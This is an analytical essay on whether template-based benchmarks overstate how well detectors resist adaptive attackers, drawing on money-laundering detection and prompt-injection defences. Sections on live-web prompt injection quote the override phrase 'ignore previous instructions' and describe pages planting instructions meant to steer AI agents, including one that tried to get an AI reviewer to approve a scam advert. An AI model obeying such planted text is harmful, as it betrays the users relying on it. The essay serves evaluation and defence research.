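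The attacker's feedback also differs. In AutoDojo, the attacker can count successes, such as payments that arrive. A money launderer also learns whether a payment arrived, but not whether it raised an alert that an investigator will read next month. Similarly, a network intruder cannot conclude from a working connection that nobody noticed it.

The most successful defences against prompt injection are also the hardest to copy in money-laundering detection. They work because the agent's user is trustworthy and has said what the agent should do, so the defence can compare each action with the user's instructions. A bank can limit or delay payments, but it has no trustworthy statement of what a payment is for, because the customer who orders it may be the launderer.

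## Does a lower score on adaptive attacks prove that the old score was inflated?

A lower score on adaptive attacks does not by itself prove that the old score was inflated. A score can fall because the new attacks evade the detector, which is what critics of template-based benchmarks have in mind. It can also fall because the new data are noisier, have worse labels or leave out useful information. If every detector's score falls but their order stays the same, the old benchmark is still good for choosing between them.

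### Harder data are not always more realistic

Wrong labels make a benchmark harder, but they do not make it a better test of a detector. For example, if a dataset labelled one honest payment as laundering for every truly illicit one, a detector that classified every payment correctly would have a measured recall of only 50%.

Chen and colleagues write that TransXion's low scores demonstrate "increased difficulty and realism". Low scores can demonstrate the difficulty, but not the realism.

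In language research, a harder test has lowered scores without showing that the old scores were inflated. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a program to pick out the hardest questions in four test sets. The program trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of each question, then discards the questions that most of them get right. On one test set, most of the 18 models studied scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. But the stronger the filtering model, the less agreement there was among the five people who had labelled each remaining question. Some of the added difficulty may therefore have come from questions with no clear answer.

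The best defense of TransXion is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues edited only the laundering in AMLworld. The background data stayed the same, so it cannot explain the lower scores. Unguided edits raised XGBoost's AP, so editing the laundering does not by itself make it harder to find.

That second point depends on the measure, though. Unguided edits lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.963 to 0.948 and guided edits to 0.947, so by AUC the monitor's feedback made almost no difference. A fixed network also doesn't guarantee realistic changes. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, random rerouting also cut AP sharply on fixed sets of accounts, but only by redirecting legitimate payments that no launderer controls.

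Missing information is easier to check because researchers can add it back. Adding customer profiles on TransXion closed only about 8% of the AP gap between TransXion and AMLworld for both Multi-PNA and Multi-GIN. The rest of the gap could come from evasion, noise or different background data. Profiles helped less consistently on other measures. AUC fell for two of the four graph networks, and F1 fell for one.

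The reason profiles help is unclear, because TransXion's program gives each laundering role to an account whose usual activity suits it, which should make the laundering look normal for that account. If the program picks some kinds of account more often than others, a detector could improve by using the kind of account without detecting any odd behaviour. That would be an artefact of the generator, and counting how often each kind of account launders money would reveal it.

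### Datasets differ in more than their attacks

Comparing whole benchmarks is weaker evidence than the AMLworld experiment because a detector can score low for reasons other than the benchmark's difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' tables, for example, LightGBM's AUC on AMLSim is worse than guessing. If poor settings caused that, its low AUC on TransXion is not good evidence that TransXion is hard.

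Chen and colleagues argue that dataset size and the rarity of laundering probably don't fully explain why tree-based detectors do badly on TransXion, because these detectors do well on the other benchmarks by every measure. But this isn't true of SAML-D, where XGBoost's F1 was even lower than on TransXion.

All five graph networks had their lowest AUC on AMLSim, the simplest of the template-based benchmarks, rather than on TransXion. Chen and colleagues rightly reply that AP and F1 matter more to a bank, but preferring those metrics doesn't remove the other differences between the datasets.

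The most suspicious result in the comparison may be the graph networks' high scores on SAML-D. All five had an AP of at least 0.97, while XGBoost, which looked at each payment separately, did badly. Something about the shape of the payment network apparently makes the laundering easy to detect, perhaps the templates themselves or an artefact of how SAML-D connects its accounts. Either would suggest that the SAML-D scores are inflated, whether or not TransXion is realistic.

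The choice of normal cases can even reverse a result. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a detector for suspicious blockchain addresses and tests it on eight types of simulated adversary. The result reversed when the researchers corrected the test by comparing the adversaries' addresses with a background sample drawn independently of the detector. The detector could no longer separate the simulated activity from the background.

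### What did the detector train on?

Suppose a bank's detector has learned from template attacks, and launderers then change tactics. The bank wants to know how many of the new attacks this detector will catch. Training a fresh detector on the new attacks and testing it on more of them answers a different question, namely how learnable they are. Two kinds of training and two kinds of test give four scores:

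| | Tested on template attacks | Tested on adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on template attacks | The usual benchmark score | How the detector copes when launderers change tactics |
| Trained on adaptive attacks | What the new training costs on old attacks | How learnable the new attacks are |

The claim that the old score was inflated depends on comparing the scores in the top row. If Chen and colleagues retrained their detectors on each edited version of AMLworld, as they probably did, they published the top-left and bottom-right scores instead.

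*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* has all four for one kind of attack. These are the AP scores on its artificial networks:

| | Tested on unaltered payments | Tested with 10% of payments rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unaltered payments | 99% | 80% |
| Trained on rerouted payments | About 99% | About 88% |

An ordinary detector lost 19 points when the attacker rerouted payments. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right scores would give a loss of 11 points. Retraining can therefore hide much of the damage that an attack would do to a detector already in use.

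The two scores on rerouted payments come from separate searches, one against each detector. Testing both detectors on the same set of rerouted payments would also help show whether the attacks are learnable.

Retraining can also help rule out noise. If a detector trained on templates did badly on the edited laundering, but a retrained one did well on edited schemes it had not seen, the labels would have to contain something learnable. This would be strong evidence that the first detector had relied on the templates. If both did badly, the cause could be skilful evasion or bad labels.

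Researchers could easily get the missing score for edits that change the accounts, amounts and times in a scheme. They would only have to take detectors trained on the original AMLworld data and run them on the edited version.

The prompt-injection tests by Ma et al. and He et al. bear more directly on the question because they attacked existing defences without retraining them. However, filters such as PIGuard did not learn from the benchmark's own template, so these tests don't exactly fit the top row.

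Four scores may still not be enough. Phang and colleagues cite *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) as one of the studies in which training on questions written to fool a model improved results on similar questions but worsened them on questions from other sources. Testing a laundering detector on attacks from a third source would show whether the same happens there.

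### Does the edited scheme still launder the money?

An edit can lower a detector's score by making the scheme less useful to the launderer. Suppose a scheme moves $90,000 and a detector catches such schemes 90% of the time, so $9,000 gets through on average. An editor then cuts every payment to a tenth of its size, and the detector catches only 30% of the smaller schemes. Recall has fallen by 60 percentage points, but the average amount that gets through has also fallen, to $6,300.

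The launderer could run ten of the smaller schemes and get $63,000 through on average, but might need ten times as many accounts. Whether the edit counts as successful evasion depends on what those accounts cost.

TransXion's reward doesn't measure any of this. Chen and colleagues say the labels move with the money when the program inserts a scheme, so illicit payments stay illicit "by construction". This can keep each payment's label correct without ensuring that the scheme still achieves its purpose.

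The edits resemble things that launderers are known to do, but the code limits only how many edits are made, not how difficult they are. One edit might change a time by an hour, while another might require a new account at a different bank. For each version of the data, researchers could report how much money reached its destination, how long it took and how many accounts it needed. A fall in recall when these three measures stayed the same would be much better evidence of evasion.

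### Adaptive attacks become static once released

TransXion's published attacks are fixed, so later detectors can learn the patterns its generator produces, just as earlier detectors could learn a list of templates. The code is also public, so a developer could generate many more attacks of the same kind and train a detector on them.

Something similar may have happened with image classifiers. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines a public ranking of how well classifiers withstand altered images. Many of the leading classifiers had trained on huge sets of synthetic images, which were more similar to the test images than the original training images were. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could make a classifier about as robust as training on all of them. The paper concludes that the ranking may overstate robustness.

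The problem is more direct for detectors built on language models, because the test itself can end up in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers.

A frozen set of attacks may also be unfair to detectors that resemble the monitor. Phang and colleagues found that nearly every language model ranked lower when the filtering program used that same model, and none ranked higher. Laundering detectors may not follow this pattern, since the edits that hurt Multi-GIN most came from a tree-based monitor.

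A benchmark could avoid becoming outdated by making new attacks against each new detector. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) offers some support for this from language research. It compared three ways of collecting training examples over 20 rounds: without a model, with people trying to fool a fixed model, and with people trying to fool a model that was updated after each round. Examples collected without a model were better at first, but those aimed at the updated model were better in the long run. They were also more varied and contained fewer artefacts. The study was about training data, so it doesn't directly show that updated attacks make better tests.

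### Do the rankings survive?

Even if every score on a template-based benchmark were inflated, the benchmark could still show which of two detectors is more robust, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If n detectors appear in both rankings and d is the difference between a detector's two positions, then, ignoring ties:

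rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Three of the studies give enough scores to calculate it. Chen and colleagues published AP for seven laundering detectors on several benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues tested ten prompt-injection defences. In *BOND*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022) ran 14 graph anomaly detectors on networks with injected anomalies and on networks with real anomalies. Thirteen of the detectors produced results on all three networks used here.

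| Ranking on | Compared with ranking on | Number ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | TransXion | 7 | 0.00 |
| AMLworld | TransXion | 7 | 0.86 |
| Cora, injected anomalies | Amazon, injected anomalies | 13 | 0.87 |
| Cora, injected anomalies | Weibo, real anomalies | 13 | 0.10 |
| Static prompt injection | Adaptive prompt injection | 10 | 0.83 |
| Static prompt injection, best seven defences only | Adaptive prompt injection | 7 | 0.49 |

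AMLworld and TransXion rank the laundering detectors in nearly the same order, while the AMLSim ranking does not predict the TransXion ranking. If TransXion is the more realistic test, a bank could have chosen a detector sensibly using AMLworld but not AMLSim, where XGBoost came first. However, the comparison covers only seven detectors, and the benchmarks differ in their background data as well as their attacks. The experiment that edited only the laundering kept the background data the same, but it tested just two detectors. Multi-GIN had a higher AP than XGBoost on every version of AMLworld.

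Results for graph anomaly detectors show that a benchmark can agree with similar benchmarks and still be misleading. Detector rankings were similar on two networks with injected anomalies, but neither rank nor score on Cora predicted results on Weibo well. Most of the disagreement came from two closely related detectors, Radar and ANOMALOUS, which tied for first on Weibo with an AUC of 0.989 but came tenth and last on Cora. Without them, the correlation between Cora and Weibo would be about 0.6.

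For prompt injection, the static attack separated the useless defences from the better ones, but it was much worse at ranking the seven that looked good, which are the ones a buyer would choose between.

Injected anomalies can also lead researchers to adopt a training technique that may not help in practice. Perosino and colleagues tested ROSE, which adds noisy copies of the labelled anomalies to the training data. On injected anomalies, it clearly raised AP for four of the six detectors that treat the network as a table, by up to 5.2 percentage points. On real anomalies, it had no clear average benefit for any detector.

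The best-known evidence that classifiers keep their ranking on a new test comes from image classification. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers stayed the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This is reassuring about reusing a test for years, but nobody had chosen the new images to fool the classifiers.

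Rankings are less stable when the attacks change. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which ranks language models by how well they resist attacks on AI agents, reports a correlation of only 0.57 between its original ranking and one based on re-adapted attacks. About one in ten random rankings would match the original at least that closely.

Synthetic tests have proved useful for choosing detectors of factory defects. Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, used an image model to add defects of four severities to photographs of flawless products. They then picked the detector settings that worked best on these images and measured the regret, which is how far the chosen settings fell short of the best available ones on real defects:

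regret = AUC of the best settings − AUC of the chosen settings

The best settings shared by every product, chosen using real defects, gave an average regret of 0.029. Choosing settings for each product on the faintest synthetic defects reduced this to 0.016. In a smaller test, using defects made by a simple hand-written recipe reduced regret from 0.038 to 0.027, while using more realistic ones reduced it to about 0.010. Crude synthetic attacks may therefore still help in choosing a detector, though product defects, unlike adaptive attacks, don't change in response to the detector.

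The most severe defects were a poorer guide than the faintest ones, with a regret of 0.025. A test that almost every detector passes does little to rank them, which is a problem for SAML-D, where four of the five graph networks had an AP between 0.989 and 0.995. Attacks that almost every detector fails have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a stronger attack cut the average robustness score of a large collection of image classifiers from 0.20 to 0.04, and the rankings under the weaker and stronger attacks had a correlation of 0.64. Most classifiers scored close to zero under the stronger attack, so small differences could decide their order.

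## Do real adversaries adapt in the ways these tests assume?

Known attackers mostly use simple methods that others have used before, and few of them could get the feedback that adaptive tests provide. But the record contains only attacks that somebody noticed, which makes adaptation look rarer than it is. A template-based score may be about right for launderers who keep to the templates, and it misleads a bank only to the extent that the bank's launderers depart from them.

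### Do launderers know the alert thresholds?

Launderers have adapted to a public rule. A 1970 US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting large sums into smaller ones to stay under the limit, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986. This adaptation is now a standard template. SAML-D, for example, includes payments that stay below the reporting threshold.

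Banks also set their own thresholds for raising alerts, which they keep secret. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested whether launderers had found out what they were. They used data from 2019 on two types of transaction at Spar Nord, the Danish bank whose data also lie behind SynthAML. There were about 50,000 transactions of type A and 250,000 of type B, each type with its own threshold. (The bank does not disclose what the types are.)

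A launderer who knows the threshold and wants to make as few payments as possible will pay amounts just below it. Payments should then pile up below the threshold and be missing above it. Jensen and colleagues sorted the payments into bins by size, fitted a smooth curve to the bins farther from the threshold, and used it to predict the bins near it:

smurfing estimate = (observed − predicted share just below the threshold) + (predicted − observed share above it)

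Both shares are percentages of all payments. The table compares estimates from simulated payments with those from the bank. The test can cover one, two or three bins above the threshold.

| Type | Bins above | Simulated, no smurfing | Simulated, 0.5% of payments split | Real payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.06 | 1.20 | −0.97 |
| A | 2 | −0.46 | 1.05 | −3.22 |
| B | 1 | −0.02 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
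| B | 2 | −0.02 | 1.50 | −0.27 |
| B | 3 | −0.05 | 1.88 | −0.46 |

None of the real estimates was significantly above zero, so Jensen and colleagues found no evidence of smurfing or of leaked thresholds. As a second check, they compared payments in the month before the bank abolished the type A threshold, in 2020 or 2021, with payments in the same month a year later. The two distributions were similar (p = 0.26).

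The result for type B is more convincing than the result for type A, where the curve evidently fits real payments less well than simulated ones. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of type A payments raised the two-bin estimate by about 1.5 points, but the same rise would still leave the real estimate well below zero. The before-and-after check is also too insensitive to detect splitting at this rate. With roughly 4,200 type A payments a month, the two distributions would have to differ by about 3 percentage points somewhere for the result to be significant, and splitting 0.5% of payments would shift them by only about half a point.

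Laundering may also be too rare for the method to detect. When launderers split only 0.1% of the simulated payments, two of the three type B tests detected the splitting, but neither type A test did. For type B, 0.1% is 250 payments, so if launderers made far fewer than that, they could have split every one unnoticed. Jensen and colleagues write that the null result "cannot prove the effectiveness" of the bank's controls.

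A launderer who doesn't know the threshold can also keep every payment small, which takes more payments but leaves no cluster just below the threshold. The study therefore suggests that launderers at this bank were not exploiting precise knowledge of one rule. It does not show that they never change their methods, and it did not examine the shapes of their schemes.

Some launderers have more help than others. Jensen and colleagues point to several cases in which bank employees helped criminals, who might then learn the thresholds directly. Levi and Soudijn (2020) note that complex laundering often depends on hired professionals from outside the criminal's usual circle. Someone who launders for many clients has more chances to learn what gets through than someone who does it once.

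### Simple tricks against phishing and intrusion detectors

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers in practice rely on simple tactics. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would raise a detector's error fastest, and calculating it exactly requires access to the model. Many published attacks use gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in a public database of AI failures that involved computing one.

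They then looked at a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades and that still worked.

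This evidence supports the claim about gradients, but it gives little reason to trust a template-based score. Pages unlike the training data are a coverage problem, and they confused the detector whether or not anyone had designed them to. The sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it excludes any phishing page the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for.

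Real attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and the system doesn't return its verdict immediately. An attack that beats one model in a laboratory might be blocked on Facebook before it reaches that model.

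Later papers have mostly taken the same side:

- *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) objects that earlier reviews of such attacks ignored how detectors change over time.
- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them, without malice.
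- *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) complains that even recent attacks on a wider range of systems remain theoretical.
- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot normally query an intrusion detector, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It proposes a cheap alternative to the usual defences, so it has a reason to play down the threat.

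Attackers can adapt without gradients, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. People can do something similar by hand. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were hidden, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

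The editor in TransXion and the attackers in AutoDojo and BrowseSafe-Adapt don't need the target's gradients either. The criticism therefore applies mainly to studies that give the attacker full access to the model, as most studies of image classifiers do. Apruzzese and colleagues also qualify their title. At the end of their slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

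### Prompt injections on live websites

Prompt injection is easier to study in the wild because much of it sits on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and two databases of internet-connected machines for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After the matches were checked, partly by hand, 15,387 planted instructions remained.

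The wording was highly repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar texts into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 cases, was an instruction for the AI system to return a series of random numbers.

These counts also give a rough estimate of how often new templates appear. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next case uses an unseen template by dividing the number of templates seen exactly once by the number of cases. Here 144 templates occurred once in 15,387 cases, so the estimate is about 0.9%. A filter that recognised all 363 templates would recognise the template in about 99% of further cases from the same source.

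That figure probably exaggerates how uniform the attackers are. Five of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on only one or two hosts (roughly, websites), yet together they made up 28% of all cases. A site owner who copies a text onto a thousand pages is counted a thousand times. The search also looked for known phrases, so it would have missed subtler wording. Many of those phrases are attempts to replace the model's task outright, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the texts found were too.

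Many of the people who wrote these texts were not criminals. Thousands of the texts were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors, while only 13 were meant to extract secret data.

The injections planted in web pages rarely worked, and the people who planted them seem to have done little about it. In a test where 13 models summarised pages, the models followed the planted instruction in at most 4% of runs for any page format. Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive, 66% had already contained an injection a year earlier. The archive check did not require the text to be the same, so some of the injections may have been revised. The check also started from pages that still had an injection, which favours long-lived ones.

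Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from its own search of public pages. Most of what it found was pranks, advice to AI systems, and attempts to improve search rankings or keep AI systems away. Attackers had not adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. However, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Other researchers have found more elaborate attacks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions. One page advertising a scam used several at once to try to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns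 that also manipulated search results to make AI agents more likely to visit the page.

The *BrowseSafe++* collection is also more varied. Chen and colleagues added fake policy updates and fake verification requests to their attack types because they often found both on live sites. In 24% of the page pairs, the injected text shared no language with the page around it. Many real prompt injections are thus copied, and a smaller share are more inventive, though nobody has measured that share well.

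### What the tests give the attacker

Adaptive tests differ greatly in how much they let the attacker know.

| Attacker | Information in the tests | What a real attacker would usually see | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer | A detection score after every edit (TransXion) | Blocked payments and frozen accounts | Accounts, money, perhaps arrest |
| Network intruder | Often the detector's gradients | Whether the connection still works | Loss of access, and a warning to the defender |
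| Web author | Success counts (AutoDojo) or a record of the agent's actions (BrowseSafe-Adapt) | Visits to the page, and any payment or message that arrives | Usually just the time to edit the page |

Of the real adversaries, a web author is closest to the attacker these tests assume. AutoDojo tells the attacker how many attempts succeeded, which a web author could realistically find out unless the aim is to change a summary that only the user reads. BrowseSafe-Adapt gives the attacker more information than is realistic, because a web author would not normally see why an agent refused.

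Launderers fit these tests' assumptions least. TransXion's score depends on knowing exactly which transactions are illicit, and even the bank doesn't know that. To practise this way, a launderer would need a substitute detector and labelled data. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* gives its attacker even more knowledge and defends this as a deliberately cautious assumption.

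Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, describe a more plausible launderer, though in a theoretical model and not from observation. This launderer sees only which transactions the authorities froze in the past, and responds by splitting payments, changing their timing or route, or replacing accounts. The aim is to maximise:

expected amount laundered − (probability of detection × cost of detection)

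The second term explains why a launderer may not search for weaknesses as persistently as a program does. The contest winners lost little by making 320 queries, but a launderer who learned only from the bank would have to risk 320 schemes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

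### Why adaptive attackers are missing from the record

Suppose 1,000 people launder money through a bank. The detector catches 90% of the 950 who use familiar patterns and 10% of the 50 who adapt, so the bank catches 855 of the first group and 5 of the second. An estimate based on its case files would put the share of launderers who adapt at 0.6%, when the true share is 5%.

The detector in this example catches 86% of all launderers, slightly below its template-based score of 90%. But if the 50 who adapt are professionals who move half of the money, the schemes it catches account for only half of the total. A bank that cares about the amount of money laundered should give those 50 launderers much more weight than their share of all launderers.

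The real-world sources also leave out attacks that nobody detected. A live page could enter *BrowseSafe++* only if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had flagged it. Unit 42 concedes that defenders have limited visibility into which techniques succeed. Authorities recover so little laundered money that many laundering methods may be unrecorded. The undetected attackers may not be adaptive, since crude laundering also goes unnoticed when nobody looks for it.

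AI tools may make adaptation more common by making attacks easier to vary. Google says that attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers the cost of an attack, but it gives no figures. BrowseSafe-Adapt is better evidence that automation works, because a program rewrote its attacks without human help, but it does not show how many criminals do the same. Money launderers could also use a language model to plan new schemes easily, but they would still need accounts to carry them out.

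### When a template-based benchmark is the right tool

Much everyday crime is repetitive, so a detector that misses known patterns is a bad detector, and testing for this with a template-based benchmark takes little effort.

A static benchmark works well as a regression test, which checks that a change to a system has not broken something that used to work. Suppose a bank retrains its detector on recent cases, and recall on a fixed set of fan-ins falls from 95% to 60% at the same false-positive rate. Static attacks are an advantage here because the fall must mean that the detector has got worse at catching them. Such a test would also reveal the catastrophic forgetting that Deprez and colleagues warn about.

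A second use of these benchmarks is to check that a detector covers every known type of scheme. This requires a separate score for each pattern, because an overall score can hide a complete failure on one of them. In the HI-Small dataset, a detector could miss every transaction in the "random" pattern and still catch 94% of the laundering that follows a listed pattern. The list of patterns has to be up to date, and the background data should resemble the bank's own, or the results may have little bearing on the bank's customers.

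Templates are also useful for a first comparison between detectors. The AutoDojo rankings suggest that a buyer could use a fixed attack to shorten the list of candidates, but not to choose the best one.

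## How should a detector be tested when only synthetic attacks exist?

Synthetic attacks can reveal a lot about a detector if testers look at more than the benchmark score. The procedure below has eight steps, and those that take the least effort mostly come first because an artefact or a vaguely described attacker can invalidate all later measurements.

The tester should fix the threshold at one false-positive rate for the whole procedure and leave the test data unused until the final evaluation. Arp and colleagues recommend separating test data early. In 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed, the model at least partly benefited from information it would not have in practice.

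### 1. Write down what the attacker can do

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change and observe, and what resources the attack requires. For prompt injection, Ma and colleagues limit the attacker's feedback and let the attacker write in only one place that the agent reads, without altering the surrounding text.

In a threat model for money laundering, the attacker might have to deliver $50,000 to a certain account within 30 days. The attacker may open two extra accounts, can see when accounts are frozen but can't see alerts, and loses an account whenever a scheme fails. Without such limits, the detector's recall might be low only because the attacker had impossible powers. More than half of the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed had a threat model that was at least partly inadequate.

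The tester should write down the limits before seeing any results. If two colleagues disagree about whether an edit is allowed, the threat model is still too vague.

### 2. Try to beat the benchmark with a trivial rule

The tester ranks the accounts by one feature at a time, such as number of partners, average payment or time of day, and compares each ranking with the detector's. Training a small model on details that should carry no information, such as account numbers or the order of the records, also helps, because an artefact may appear only in a combination of features.

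If a trivial rule scores nearly as well as the detector, the tester has to decide whether the clue it relies on would exist in real laundering. If not, the generator needs repair. The tester can then measure the artefact gap by running the same detector, without retraining, on the repaired attacks. Finding no good rule is only mildly reassuring, since the tester may have tried the wrong ones.

### 3. Hold out whole templates

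The detector should be trained on some templates and tested on others. Related templates belong on the same side of the split. For example, a scatter-gather scheme begins with a fan-out, so a detector trained on fan-outs has already seen part of it. Ideally, people who have never seen the detector write the test templates.

The tester then calculates recall separately for each template and bases the confidence interval on the spread between templates. An interval that shrinks as the generator produces more schemes from the same templates understates the uncertainty. Similar recall on old and new templates suggests that the detector generalizes only if the new templates differ substantially from the old ones.

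### 4. Apply random edits as a control

Before optimising anything, the tester applies random edits to the held-out schemes. This random attacker should have the same permitted edits and the same number of attempts as the adaptive attacker in the next step. If the adaptive attacker keeps the best of 100 versions, the random one should too.

This control measures how much damage random edits and repeated tries do without guidance. If single random edits make the schemes easier to catch, the editing program may be leaving detectable traces of its own. If guided edits later do no better than random ones, the guidance has not helped.

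### 5. Attack the detector at several budgets

Now the attacker uses the detector's responses to improve each scheme. The tester plots recall against the attacker's budget, because recall at a single budget can be misleading. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget.

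Recall should never rise as the budget grows if the attacker keeps the best version found so far, so a rise means there is a bug. If recall is still falling at the largest budget, the search stopped too early to show the worst case.

The tester should use more than one attack method and count the attacker's best result for each case. He et al. ran six adaptive methods against their defence, with an average success rate of 2.92% on one model. With 40 cases per method, that is 7 successes in 240 runs. If those successes fell on seven different cases, an attacker who could try all six methods would succeed in 7 of 40 cases, or 17.5%. Nasr et al. used human attackers as well as automated ones, which guards against weaknesses that all the automated attacks share.

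### 6. Check that the attack still achieves its goal

For laundering, the tester can replay the edited payments and record the money delivered, the time taken and the accounts used. For prompt injection, the attack success rate already includes this check, because it excludes text that gets past a filter but has no effect.

This check should run during the search, because otherwise the search may use up its budget on useless schemes. If the money delivered falls along with recall, this may be happening.

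### 7. Attack again after any retraining

A detector needs a new search for attacks that evade it whenever it is retrained, its threshold changes, or a filter is added. After retraining, the search needs to include at least one method that wasn't used in the training.

He et al. explain why old attacks are a poor test. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to reuse one trick that works, so thousands of training examples may expose the defender to very little variety. A detector that catches nearly all the old attacks but few of the new ones is a sign of this problem.

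### 8. Keep part of the generator private and renew it

The tester should keep some templates and types of edit private, and replace them once developers have had detailed feedback on them. Keeping only the random seed private is not enough if the generator's code is public. Arp and colleagues note that new methods come to depend indirectly on the characteristics of a public dataset as these become known, and they advise adding more recent data.

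A detector that improves every year on the public templates but not on the private ones is probably learning the benchmark. Outsiders cannot check the private templates for artefacts, so a second team should repeat step 2 on them.

### Is the detector robust, or is the attack weak?

Step 5 may find almost no successful attacks. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues helps to interpret such a result by giving the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For an image classifier, it works like this:

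1. Take an image and the largest change the attacker may make to it. Generate 999 slightly altered copies inside that limit and, in most cases, one copy exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the 999 inner copies in one class, and the copy at the limit in the other.
3. Run the original attack on this modified network. At least one permitted change now flips the answer, so a good attack should find one.
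4. Make 400 random guesses as a control.

An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the 512 images tested. The network's earlier layers stay the same because they probably contain whatever obstructs the attack on the real defence.

The success rate of random guesses indicates how hard the test is. For one defence, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing the test was little evidence that an attack was strong. A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guesses then succeed about as often, or if the attack never reaches that success rate on any version, the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

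In one case, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Part of the network had kept changing during the attack when it should have been frozen. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%. On the real defence, the repaired attack cut accuracy from 60% to about 1%.

Some defences combine a classifier with a separate detector that rejects altered images. An attack on these has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, it must find a planted image that escapes the detector, and in the inverted version, it must find one that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the regular version by luck but should do poorly on the inverted one. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy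 from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound. One attack passed with a perfect score even though its original users had mistakenly run it against the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not detect this mistake because the modified classifier is always right before the attack.

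An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke published defences fell short of 95%. A successful attack proves a weakness even if the search was poor, so the test matters mainly when the search finds no successful attack.

The method should work with little change on a neural laundering detector. For each scheme, the tester would choose one edited version that a launderer could afford and train a new last layer to treat it as honest. Detectors built from decision trees have no such layer, so the tester could instead build an exception into a copy of the detector. The exception would lower the score gradually as a scheme approaches the planted version, because a drop only at an exact match would give even a good search nothing to guide it.

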